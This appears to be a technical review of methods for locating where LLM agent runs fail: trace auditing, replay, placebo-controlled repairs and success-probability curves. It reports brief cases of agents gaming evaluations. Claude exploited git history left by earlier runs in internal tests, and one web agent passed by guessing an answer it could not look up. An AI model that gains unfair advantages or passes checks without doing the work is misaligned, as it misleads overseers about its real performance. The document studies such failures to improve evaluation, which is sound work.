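3. An investigating agent reads the shortened trace with this guess in mind. It can open any hidden result before it names a step and explains its choice.

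The table compares TrajAudit with simpler methods on RootSE, all without access to a correct solution. Every method used Claude Sonnet 4.5, except in the last row.

| Method | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace at once | 24.5% | 52.0% |
| Judge one step at a time | 22.6% | 44.1% |
| Keep choosing the half that contains the error | 11.8% | 39.2% |
| List all errors by type, then choose one (TRAIL) | 30.4% | 50.0% |
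| TrajAudit | 52.0% | 65.7% |
| TrajAudit with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | 70.6% |

TrajAudit's lead over the simpler methods is too large to be luck, but with only 102 runs, the 95% interval around its 52.0% extends from 42% to 61%. Gemini's advantage over Claude is four runs, but it was worse at explaining the failure. Its explanations matched the annotators' in 45.9% of cases, compared with 52.9% for Claude, so a developer who relies on the explanation will be misled about half the time.

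Accuracy on everyday failures is probably lower. Wang and colleagues kept only runs that failed exactly one test, because a run that fails several may contain several separate mistakes. This removed 262 of the 364 runs that had passed their earlier checks.

In 81% of its misses, TrajAudit chose a step after the labeled one, and the average delay was 14.5 steps. On the website run, a tool with this tendency might well choose step 23, where git reported an error, over step 2. When the labeled error fell in the first fifth of a run, accuracy was 19% to 26%, depending on the model. For errors near the middle, it was 54% to 57%, probably because the tool could compare the sound work before the error with the faulty work after it.

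This weakness matters because many errors come early. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the decisive error had occurred by step 7 in half of the failed runs, although the median run lasted 27 steps. Their two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label. But both worked from Claude Opus 4.6's first draft of every label, which may have raised their agreement.

### What a pass rate hides

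A run may fail because of a fault in the test rather than the agent. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. One of the company's researchers then found that the grader had rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some results varied by chance, so no one could have reproduced them exactly. With these faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. The new scaffold may account for some of the 53-point increase.

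In another case, METR's task instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions failed, and so did worse than models that ignored them. More runs would have narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong number without exposing either problem.

Errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks suggest that such faults are common. Wang and colleagues started with 500 candidate traces for RootSE, then discarded 88 because the task description was ambiguous and 48 because the tests checked requirements that the description didn't mention. More than a quarter of the candidates were therefore unfair to the agent. Anthropic advises testers to suspect the task when a leading model attempts it many times and always fails.

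A passed run can be misleading too. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the git history left by earlier runs. An agent can also pass by luck. The agent in the website example acted on an unchecked assumption about where it was. If it had happened to start in the folder above the repository, its search would have worked, and the grader would have recorded a pass that gave no sign of the unchecked assumption.

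Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Most of these successes were due to more than luck, since the agent responded to at least one error message or similar signal in 92% of successful runs. Only 37% of failed runs included such a response while recovery was still possible.

Some forbidden actions don't change the result. If a customer-service agent opens an unrelated customer's file and closes it, the database stays the same and only the trace contains the lookup.

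### A tidy transcript and an empty field

A run can also read well and still fail. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveler who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent asks for the booking reference, looks up the reservation and says it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty.

A careful reader of the whole trace could catch this failure, because the trace contains no call that changes the booking. It is harder to catch an agent that changes the wrong booking, because the trace shows a valid call and a confirmation from the tool. The reader has to know which booking the agent should have changed.

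ThinkingBox is a testing system that starts every run from the same known records, in a separate copy of the tools. After the run, a program compares the resulting records with what the task required. The agent may take any route, so it doesn't fail for making its lookups in an unexpected order. A language model judges only what can't be checked in the records, such as whether the agent told the traveler that the hotel doesn't guarantee a quiet room.

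The benchmark has 507 workflows in five business areas, and each model attempts each workflow 20 times. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, used the traces to sort the failed runs of 14 models. On average, the failures divided as follows:

| What the trace shows | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A tool error or failed lookup from which the agent didn't recover | 79.9% |
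| A successful change to the records, but the wrong one | 10.3% |
| Some action, then an incomplete or contradictory ending | 7.0% |
| Lookups, but no attempt at the required change | 2.9% |

Readers are most likely to miss wrong changes, because the trace may contain nothing that looks like an error. Wrong changes made up 2.0% of failures for Claude Opus 5, the most successful model, and 27.8% for OpenAI's older o3-pro, or about 0.7% of all Opus 5 runs and 22% of all o3-pro runs. Li and colleagues describe the categories as things an observer can see, not as unique causes. That caution is right, particularly for tool errors, the largest category, because a run can hit a tool error and still succeed.

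### One run, in hindsight

All these labels are judgments made about a single run after it has ended, and knowing the ending makes a large difference. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginnings of runs, without the results, and asked whether each run was already beyond recovery. Even when given the task's requirements, the model recognized only 28.8% of the cases that annotators had placed past that point. At most 8.7% of failures triggered a warning before the run reached that point. A better monitor might catch more, but some steps probably look decisive only because of what happened later.

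Judges may also disagree about the same failure. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, gave three language models the same final answers along with the correct ones, and the models disagreed about the detailed causes of the errors. They had less information than someone with the full trace, but the experts who labeled RootSE didn't always agree either.

A more basic problem is that the next run may fail somewhere else. On ThinkingBox, GPT-5.4 passed 128 workflows all 20 times and failed 45 all 20 times. It had mixed results on the other 334, about two thirds of the total. A failed trace from one of those workflows shows one way the agent can fail, but not whether it is the usual way. Suppose nine in ten of the refund agent's failures come from a skipped policy lookup and one in ten from a timeout. A developer who reads one failed run has a 10% chance of seeing the timeout,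 and could then spend a week on the less common problem.

This objection is much weaker when the fault lies in a tool, an instruction or a grader, because the engineer can examine the faulty part directly, without running the agent again. For example, an engineer can read METR's instruction next to its grading rule and see that they conflict, or type the website agent's command in a folder with no repository and see that it has no effect and prints nothing, every time. One trace is enough to find a defect like that, and reading it takes far less work than the hundreds of runs needed for a precise failure rate.

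The trace still doesn't show how many failures the defect causes. The booking tool labels the ticket "non-refundable" in every run, yet the refund agent paid the customer in three runs out of five. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that a content filter had cut off a coordinating agent in nearly half of one system's failed runs. A single trace could reveal the filter, but not how often it cut off the agent.

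## If a changed agent succeeds on a rerun, did the change fix the failure?

A success after a change can be luck, and retries make a lucky success more likely. Suppose the refund agent succeeds at a request in 40% of fresh runs, and the developer adds to its instructions a sentence that has no effect. If the developer then allows up to three attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

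Counting successes before and after the change is better, but small counts are weak evidence. If the agent succeeds in 4 of 10 runs before the change and 8 of 10 after, the improvement could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test gives a 0.17 probability of a split at least this uneven if the 12 successes had fallen at random among the 20 runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 40% to 80%, the developer needs about 25 runs of each version.

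Starting from failures makes the problem worse. If tasks have different success rates *p*, the share of failed runs that would succeed on one unchanged rerun is

E[*p*(1 − *p*)] / E[1 − *p*].

DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold has a success rate of 34.4% and an average within-task variance of about 0.11, so a failed task has about a 17% chance of succeeding on a rerun even if the agent hasn't changed. A developer who made a useless change and reran every failed task once would appear to have fixed about one failure in six.

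The remedy is to run the old version as a control, as often as the new one, on the same tasks, over the same period and with the same limit on attempts. The effect of the change is the success rate with it minus the success rate without it. The test should include tasks the agent has passed, with the same control, because a change can break those too. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 54 successful web-agent runs three times each with nothing changed, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. A developer who had changed the agents before the reruns might have blamed the change for those failures.

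### Replaying a run up to one step

Fresh runs can compare two versions of an agent, but they are poorly suited to testing a diagnosis such as "this run went wrong at step 7", because a fresh run may never reach the same situation. Replay recreates that situation, so the tester can change one step and keep everything before it the same.

Luan and colleagues built a replay tool called SymTrace for systems of several agents. During the original run, it records the task, the starting state and the configuration, along with every request to a model or tool and the result that came back. It also stores the run's execution graph and, because such a graph can allow several orders, the order in which the events happened. Replay then works as follows:

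1. SymTrace restarts the system from the recorded starting state.
2. When the system sends a request to a model or tool, SymTrace intercepts it and compares its position and content with the next record. If they match, SymTrace returns the recorded result. If they don't, the replay stops.
3. At the chosen step, SymTrace adds the tester's advice to the request and sends it to the live model. From there on, all models and tools are live.

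For the refund agent's refusal, the replay would return the recorded booking and then rerun the model's decision with an added reminder to look up the policy.

The debugger rr reproduces a program down to its individual instructions. SymTrace reproduces only what passes between the system and its models and tools, and it guarantees the same history up to the chosen step under four conditions:

- The task, starting state, code and configuration are the same.
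- The system's own software is deterministic, so the same state and the same results always lead to the same next request.
- The recording includes everything that affected the state, including scheduling decisions and outside inputs.
- The tool checks every request before it returns a recorded result.

The model itself doesn't have to be deterministic, since SymTrace doesn't call it before the chosen step.

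Replaying a recorded result does not repeat the action that produced it, however. If the refund agent had paid a customer early in the run, the replay would return the old payment confirmation, but the reset database would contain no payment. An agent that checked the account later would find a contradiction that the original agent never faced. The tester can avoid this by executing the payment again in the reset database or by restoring a copy of the database saved after the payment. Luan and colleagues included all their failures in the study, whether or not the failures depended on outside state such as a database.

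### What targeted advice added on 536 failed runs

The study used 200 web tasks from two benchmarks, AssistantBench and WebArena-Verified Hard. Three multi-agent frameworks (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One) each attempted every task once, using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature zero. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. Three annotators marked the earliest step at which someone could have acted on the error, and a fourth made the final decision. The first three all agreed on the step in 74% of cases. The annotators also sorted the failures into four types adapted from the MAST taxonomy.

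In their first test, Luan and colleagues found that the same failure recurred in 67.97% of plain reruns and in 80.78% of replays that resumed at the marked step without any advice. A language model judged whether two failures were the same. A check of 72 of its verdicts confirmed five errors, all of them recurrences it had missed.

Replay raised the recurrence rate only modestly, mainly because most replays rebuilt very little. In 71% of cases, only two or three events preceded the marked step, and replay raised the rate in those cases by about 10 percentage points. When nine or more events preceded the step, the increase was about 26 points.

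They then compared six ways of repairing the failures:

| Method | Restarts from | Added advice | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | The beginning | None | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Self-reflection | The beginning | The old answer and a request to reflect on it | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Critic | The beginning | The old answer and general criticism | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Last step | The last step | A general request to recheck | 1 | 1.31% |
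| Random step | A random step | A general request to recheck | 1 | 3.73% |
| Suspicious step | A step with signs of trouble | The type of problem and the evidence for it | 1 | 20.15% |

The reflection and critic methods did no better than plain reruns, so there is no evidence that their advice repaired anything. An accepted answer can also be weak evidence that the agent did the task properly. In one plain rerun, the agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. It could not get the weather records, so it answered 30% based on general historical patterns, said that it had done this, and passed.

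The suspicious-step method repaired 108 failures, nearly three times as many as plain reruns did. It uses fixed rules to look for signs such as a repeated action or an ignored error, and a language model then confirms or rejects them without seeing the correct answer. The method intervenes at the first step that scores high enough.

Either the targeted advice or simply resampling at that step could explain this result. The random-step and last-step controls restarted at other steps and received vaguer advice, so either difference could account for the gap. The scoring formula favors early steps and steps where an agent chose an action, and a restart at such a step may succeed more often even without advice. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the choice of step and the advice together. The experiment lacked a control that restarted at the same suspicious step with nothing added.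 The unadvised replays in the first experiment are close to that control, but they resumed at the annotators' step, and that experiment counted recurring failures, not successes. A fifth group, given the general request at the suspicious step, would also show how much the specific evidence matters.

Luck is still unlikely to account for all of the 20%, because three whole reruns repaired only 7%. But the plain reruns may have been a weak comparison. Every attempt at a web task requires at least one call to the agent's model, and the 499 failures that the reruns never repaired should have taken three attempts each, or 1,497 in total. The paper's tables list only 1,021 API calls for all the plain reruns, so either the count is incomplete or many of the reruns ended almost at once.

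### A placebo at the same step

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, include the control that Luan and colleagues left out. Their agents worked in a simulated back office of an online shop, handling late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. Thirteen models each read 62 failed runs, and for each run named one step and one replacement action. The software rebuilt the state before that step by executing the recorded actions again, and checked that every result was identical to the original. It then carried out the replacement and let the original agent finish the task, five times. For the *placebo*, it did the same with the agent's own original action. The score is the difference:

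causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action.

One of the 62 runs was a 44-step refund case. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and it failed only because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The table shows three of the proposed repairs.

| Step | Replacement action | Successes with it | Successes with the original action |
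|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 34 | Look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund a larger amount on one order | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last repair seems to have done harm, since the agent's original refund was correct and left it a fair chance of finishing the job. Without the placebo, the repair would have looked merely useless. But five continuations are a small sample. By Fisher's test, only the first difference is significant at the usual 5% level, and only just (*p* = 0.048). For the other two, *p* is 0.17.

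This score doesn't measure whether a repair addresses the cause of the failure. In the first repair, the new email did the missing work itself. This proves that changing the email was enough to save the run, but it doesn't explain why the agent wrote a bad one, and the agent may do so again in a later run. Canale and Soulis also say that an effective intervention need not coincide with the earliest cause.

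The placebo matters even for failures that seem stable. Canale and Soulis kept only tasks that the agent failed in at least two of three attempts, and only runs that rarely recovered when restarted before their first irreversible action. Yet when the software picked a random step in these runs and repeated the agent's own action, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. The control therefore has to start at the same step as the repair. Kimi K3's repairs led to success 53.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro's 53.2%, but after subtracting the placebo the scores were 48.4 and 42.3 points, because DeepSeek more often chose steps from which the agent would have recovered anyway. (No difference between any two of the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.)

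Canale and Soulis also tried to collect repeatable failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. It passed 92% of its 210 attempts, and only three of its failures met the first test of repeatability. When the software restarted those three with the agent's own action, the reruns succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. A developer who studies one failed trace from an agent like that will mostly be studying failures that happened by chance.

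### Testing a diagnosis by editing the run

*DoVer*, short for "do then verify", uses intervention to test a diagnosis. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, split each failed run wherever the agents made a new plan, since each plan may fail for its own reason. For each part, a language model names a faulty step and rewrites the plan or instruction there. The system then resumes from a saved state, three times. The outcome determines the verdict:

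- The diagnosis is *validated* if at least two of the three runs succeed.
- It is *partially validated* if fewer succeed but at least two runs follow the new instruction and get noticeably further.
- It is *refuted* if at least two runs follow the instruction and get hardly any further.
- Everything else is *inconclusive*.

In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that the web-browsing agent had failed to find a file. The edit told it to open the file, which it already had open, and it failed again. In an inconclusive case, the edit told the same agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for doing so. Ma and colleagues then added a scrolling tool and better handling of PDF files, and DoVer could then solve that case and two others. Inconclusive verdicts can therefore be useful to a developer. They made up 29% to 67% of verdicts, depending on the set of tasks.

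With Magentic-One, the edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on two harder sets of tasks and 27.5% on an easier one. With MathChat, which solves school mathematics problems from a collection called GSMPlus, they succeeded 49.0% of the time. Ma and colleagues don't report how often runs from the same points would have succeeded without an edit. If that chance were 40%, a useless edit would still succeed in at least two of three runs, and so be "validated", 35% of the time.

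In *MASIF*, a later study, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) looked at small errors in the middle of runs. For each setup, they restarted 50 failed runs at such errors, once with the original step left in place and once with a correction by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| System and tasks | Success, original step | Success, corrected step | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 (33.0 to 60.0) |
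| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) |
| ChatDev, MMLU | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 (15.8 to 39.9) |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) |

On GSMPlus, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded when restarted without changes, close to the 49.0% DoVer achieved with the same kind of system and problems. Most of DoVer's success there may therefore have come from resampling. The two studies used different failed runs, however, so the difference between these figures is not a reliable measure of what DoVer added. For Magentic-One on GAIA, very few runs succeeded after a restart alone, so luck probably doesn't explain DoVer's results on similar tasks.

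A change can make an agent succeed without fixing the suspected error. The model that wrote DoVer's edits was given the correct answer to each task and told not to reveal it, but its edits could still have steered the agents toward that answer. In the study by Huang and colleagues, a strong model did one step of the work, which might help at many steps, not only at the supposed error. Having the strong model do a randomly chosen step instead would test this. Canale and Soulis limit such help by allowing only one action and deleting free-text explanations from it.

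Huang and colleagues also restarted successful runs. On GAIA, only 36.7% of these succeeded again with the original step unchanged, so a repair tested on them without a control would seem to break most of them. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) uses paired runs for the same reason. It compares an agent that refreshes its information or replans with one that continues unchanged from the same state, which shows the runs that recovery harms as well as those it rescues.

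### Whether the restored state is the right one

All of these tests depend on restoring the earlier state correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that testers should measure this instead of assuming it. They saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, restored each one, and continued with a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored copies all agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

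Computers take their "random" numbers from a long fixed sequence, and the saved states had left out the current position in that sequence. The copies all started from the same wrong position, so their tool failures matched each other's but not the original run's. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, every copy matched the original. Comparing copies with each other would never have exposed the mistake, and neither would the final grade, which never changed in this experiment.

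How exact the restoration has to be depends on the claim. The tester needs an exact replay to say what would have happened in one particular run, and that may be impossible with a model on another company's servers. To show that a change raises the chance of success from a given point, the tester only needs restored runs to succeed as often as the original would have, which repeated runs can check. Starting the runs with and without the change from the same restored copy keeps the comparison fair even if the copy is slightly wrong, but the result may then not apply to the run that failed.

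### Choosing where to intervene without replaying

Testing every step of a 50-step run this way takes 1,000 continuations, ten with a change and ten without at each step. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* proposes predicting which events a replay would show to matter. Its small statistical model uses 13 features of each event, such as how central the event is in the graph, whether agents disagreed there, and how uncertain the agent's model seemed. The statistical model was trained on earlier replays in which the software removed one event at a time and measured how much the rest of the run changed.

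On kinds of traces that were not in its training data, the model's top five choices included 93% of the five most influential events, compared with 73% for a simpler version. In a related test, picking five events at random found about 45%. Most of the traces were question-answering and programming exercises converted into agent-like records, so performance on real agents may be lower. On Who&When, the benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, a similar model trained on part of the benchmark identified the exact step in 37% of the algorithm-generated runs and 24% of the hand-designed ones. It was about as accurate as some much larger language models, at almost no cost.

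This can help decide where to look first. It can't show that a repair works, because it predicts the effect of deleting an event, not of replacing it with something better. The replays it learned from were also deterministic, so each deletion had only one outcome, whereas replays of most real agents vary.

### What replay leaves to chance

Replaying a run from a recorded point keeps the earlier steps the same, but the later steps can still vary. In one of Luan and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia answered the agent's request normally in the original run but refused the live request during the replay because it had received too many requests. In another, three replays with identical histories produced three different wrong answers.

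One successful continuation is therefore only one random sample. After one success in one attempt, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate from that point is 21% to 100%. After five successes in five attempts, it is still 57% to 100%. The suspicious-step method's overall repair rate is fairly precise, with an interval of 17% to 24%, because it is based on 536 failures. But each failure received only one intervention, so we can't tell which of the 108 successes the interventions caused and which were luck.

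A success rate from one point of one run is also weak evidence of how the released change will perform. The replay inserts the reminder to look up the policy just before the refusal, but the released agent would have it in its standing instructions for every customer. The model might not follow it there, or might look up the refund policy for people who only want to change a seat. To find out, the airline has to run the old and new versions from the beginning, on requests that used to fail and requests that used to succeed.

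## At which step does a failing run lose its chance of success?

Restarting an agent several times from one point in a run measures its chance of success from there. Doing this at points along the run gives a curve that shows where the chance disappeared. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) drew such curves for 107 failed runs of two coding agents. At most of the steps that language models had marked as the first mistake, the agent's chance of success had not measurably fallen.

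### The value of an unfinished run

Let *h*ₜ be the history of a run after *t* steps, meaning the task and every action and result so far. Let *B* be the maximum number of steps the agent may take. The *prefix value* *V*(*h*ₜ) is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from *h*ₜ with its remaining *B* − *t* steps. It equals the task's success rate *p* before the first step and 0 at the end of a failed run.

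Suppose the refund agent succeeds 60% of the time, and one run fails like this:

| Step | What the agent did | Value afterwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 0.6 | |
| 1 | Looked up the booking | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Concluded that "non-refundable" rules out a refund | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Drafted a refusal | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | Sent it | 0 | 0.1 |

The drops add up to 0.6, the task's success rate. This holds for any failed run of *T* steps, because every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

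(*V*(*h*₀) − *V*(*h*₁)) + (*V*(*h*₁) − *V*(*h*₂)) + … + (*V*(*h*_{T−1}) − *V*(*h*_T)) = *p* − 0.

Dividing each drop by *p* therefore gives shares of responsibility that sum to one. Step 2 gets two thirds, and steps 3 and 4 get a sixth each. A step that improves the agent's chances gets a negative share. For example, if the values were 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the drops would be 0.3, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, which still add to 0.6.

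The *decisive step* is the step with the largest drop in value, here step 2. The *point of no return* is the first point from which the value stays at or below a small threshold. Shen and colleagues set this threshold at 0.15, which puts the refund agent's point of no return after step 3. They call a failure a *cliff* if one drop makes up at least half of the total loss, as in the table, and *erosion* otherwise. A run with values of 0.6, 0.45, 0.3, 0.15 and 0 is erosion because each drop is a quarter of the total loss, so no single step is decisive.

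### A drop compares the agent with itself

Reinforcement learning uses nearly the same quantity, called the *advantage* of an action. It is the expected result after taking the action minus the average expected result over all the actions the agent might take at that point. Suppose that after reading the booking, the refund agent looks up the policy half the time and then always succeeds. The other half of the time, it draws the wrong conclusion and succeeds only 20% of the time. Its expected success rate before the choice is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The wrong conclusion has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which is the drop with its sign reversed.

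The two match exactly only if the tools always respond the same way. If the agent looks up the policy and the tool times out, the value falls even though the lookup was the right choice.

If an agent never looks up the policy, its value is 0.2 both before and after the wrong conclusion. The curve shows no drop there, although this mistake causes every failure. A drop marks a step where the run went worse than this agent's runs usually do, so the curve can't show a mistake that the agent makes every time.

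### How to measure the curve

The main agent in the study was Qwen3.6-27B in mini-swe-agent, a very simple scaffold, with a limit of 100 steps. It attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times each and succeeded in 68% of runs. It solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none. Shen and colleagues took failed runs only from the 21 tasks with two to six successes, so that each run had a chance of success to lose.

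Only 84 of the agent's 380 failed runs were on the 21 chosen tasks, while 280 were on tasks that it solved at most once in eight attempts.

For each selected run, the measurement works as follows:

1. The software executes the recorded commands again in a fresh container. After every step it compares the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring expected differences such as timestamps. It discards the run at the first mismatch.
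2. At every fifth step, and every tenth after step 50, it saves the container and lets the agent continue eight times, with new random seeds and the remaining steps.
3. Where two neighboring values differ by at least 0.25, it tests the point halfway between them, and keeps halving the interval until the drop lies between two consecutive steps.
4. It raises the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32.
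5. At the first saved point with no successes, it raises the number to 24. If all 24 fail, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 10%, which is below the threshold, so the point qualifies as a point of no return. The software then searches backward for the earliest step that also qualifies.

The software couldn't rebuild 24 of the 94 runs it tried (26%), mostly because a command had printed a random value or listed items in a different order. It rebuilt 90% of the runs that had reached the step limit but only 60% of the longer runs that had ended with a submitted answer. The study ended up with 47 failed runs and 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per run.

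The term "point of no return" overstates what the procedure establishes. The agent may still have up to a 15% chance of success from that step, and the search doesn't check every later step. In one run, the procedure certified step 76, but all eight continuations from step 96 succeeded.

### Where the runs went wrong

Of the 47 failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 runs, it came at or before the agent's first change to the code.

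One of the clearest sudden drops in success rate came in a run on a bug in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. The bug made matplotlib ignore the requested spacing between parts of a figure. The agent confirmed the bug and at step 5 read the code of the `SubFigure` class. Of 32 continuations from that step, 9 succeeded. At step 6 the agent decided that another class, `GridSpec`, must handle the spacing, and searched for that instead. None of the 32 continuations from step 6 succeeded. The search changed nothing in the project, but the agent's history now contained a wrong theory. Three of the study's four main judges put the first mistake at step 17, where the agent wrote out the theory in full, and the fourth put it at step 49, a test run that passed.

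Few of the curves are this clear. Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the fitted curves and found that it picked the step with the largest drop 28% of the time and came within three steps of it 47% of the time. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.08 even with 32 continuations, and erosion often involves several drops of similar size.

Some runs lost their chance of success only because they had too few steps left. A continuation from step 80 has 20 steps left, and 31% of all continuations ran out of steps. Shen and colleagues measured ten of the runs again, allowing a full 100 steps from every point. The decisive step stayed within three steps of its first position in six runs and came later in the other four. For those four runs, the original curve partly shows when the agent had too few steps left to finish. This is useful for deciding whether to stop a run but reveals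 little about the agent's reasoning.

### Testing the first-mistake labels

The four main judges, all OpenAI models, read each trace and used the rubric from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* to find the earliest thought or action that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and a person with a software background labeled 30 of the failed runs under the same rubric, without knowing how the runs had ended. All six judges also read ten successful runs. The procedure measured the value before and after each step that a main judge had named, with at least 16 continuations from each point.

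| Reader | Named the decisive step | Labels with no drop | Found a mistake in a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 of 47 | 30 of 46 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 47 | 30 of 46 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 of 47 | 21 of 36 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0 of 47 | 26 of 34 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 of 30 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 10 |
| Person | 2 of 30 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The four main judges gave 188 answers in total and named the decisive step in 7 of them. In 26 answers, the judge found no mistake. Of the 162 steps the judges labeled in the rest, 67 came before the decisive step and 88 after it, including 43 after the point of no return. The value did not fall at 66% of the labeled steps. The two GPT-6 judges tended to label a step too early, and the other two too late.

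The judges' agreement rate of 7 in 188 (4%) understates their accuracy. If the procedure itself finds the largest drop only 28% of the time, even a perfect judge would agree with it only about that often. The judges' rate is still far below that.

The 66% figure also depends on the size of the drop. If a step cut the agent's chance from 30% to 20%, a test with 16 continuations on each side would show no drop about a third of the time. The test would miss a cut from 40% to 10% only about 3% of the time. The measurements are therefore good evidence that the labels rarely fell on large losses, but weaker evidence that nothing was lost at those steps. The four judges' opinions also aren't all independent, because the two GPT-6 models gave the same answer on 44 of the 47 runs.

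The human annotator did no better at finding the decisive step, but was much less likely than the GPT-6 models to see a mistake in a successful run. Of the annotator's 23 labels, 18 came after the decisive step. Only ten labels fell on steps with enough continuations to measure the drop, so the figure of five in ten is very rough. The study had only one human annotator, so it also can't show how much people would differ.

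A mistake found in a successful run may be real, since most of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues checked contained an error. But the judges were told to look for errors that contribute to a wrong outcome, and software that stopped a run at every error they labeled would stop many runs that would have succeeded.

### When a restart pays

A controller, meaning software that watches a run and may stop it, needs to compare *V*(*h*ₜ), the chance of success if the run continues, with *R*(*x*, *B* − *t*), the chance that a fresh run of task *x* succeeds within the remaining steps. Restarting is better when *R* is larger.

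Restarting every run early on can't improve the success rate. Until a run of the task finishes, the average value over all its runs is still *p*, and a fresh run with fewer steps left can't do better than *p*. Early restarts help only if the controller can pick out the runs whose value has fallen. Restarting every unfinished run may help later, once the quick successes have finished and the remaining runs are worse than average.

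Shen and colleagues defined the *restart point* as the first step at which a fresh run was ahead by at least 0.10, and calculated what several rules would achieve:

| When to restart | Success on failed runs | Success on a random run |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.44 |
| At the measured restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| At the decisive step | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| At the point of no return | 0.20 | 0.53 |
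| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| At GPT-6 Astra's label | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| At GPT-5.5's label | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| At OpenAI o3's label | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The last column unfairly favors the measured curve over the labels, so it isn't good evidence that the curve helps and the labels don't. Shen and colleagues have curves only for failed runs, so they assume that the three rules based on curves never restart a run that would have succeeded. The rules based on labels do restart such runs, as often as the judge found a mistake in the ten successful examples.

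On failed runs alone, the GPT-6 labels did slightly better than the measured restart point, and always restarting at step 10 did best. Someone who knew a run would fail could restart it early without a curve. For the rules based on curves, the gain on a random run is a little under half the success rate on failed runs. By that ratio, GPT-6.1 Sol's labels would reach about 0.58 if they had the same protection. The table shows that the GPT-6 judges can't distinguish failing runs from successful ones well enough to control restarts, though even this conclusion rests on only ten successful runs.

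A test with real restarts gives better evidence. For each of the 30 runs that had a restart point, the agent made eight fresh attempts with the remaining steps. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a measured 26% for continuing. But in 13 of the runs, the restart point was step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same thing. The rule had chosen step 0 only because two estimates of the same probability differed by chance, and restarting there gained nothing (26%, against a measured 27% for continuing). In the other 17 runs, the fresh attempts succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 25% for continuing. This gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the rule picks points where the estimated value happens to be low, and the test didn't repeat the continuations.

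### A weaker agent

The second agent used a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and succeeded in 34% of runs. Across 60 failed runs and 20,720 continuations, the results for the labels were much the same as for the first agent. The judges named the decisive step in 14 of 240 answers, and the value did not fall at 63% of the labeled steps. Both GPT-6 judges found mistakes in all ten successful runs.

In nine runs, the decisive step was the last one. One of these runs had about an 85% chance of success until its 40th and final step. Three of the four main judges placed that run's first mistake at step 8, and the fourth found no mistake.

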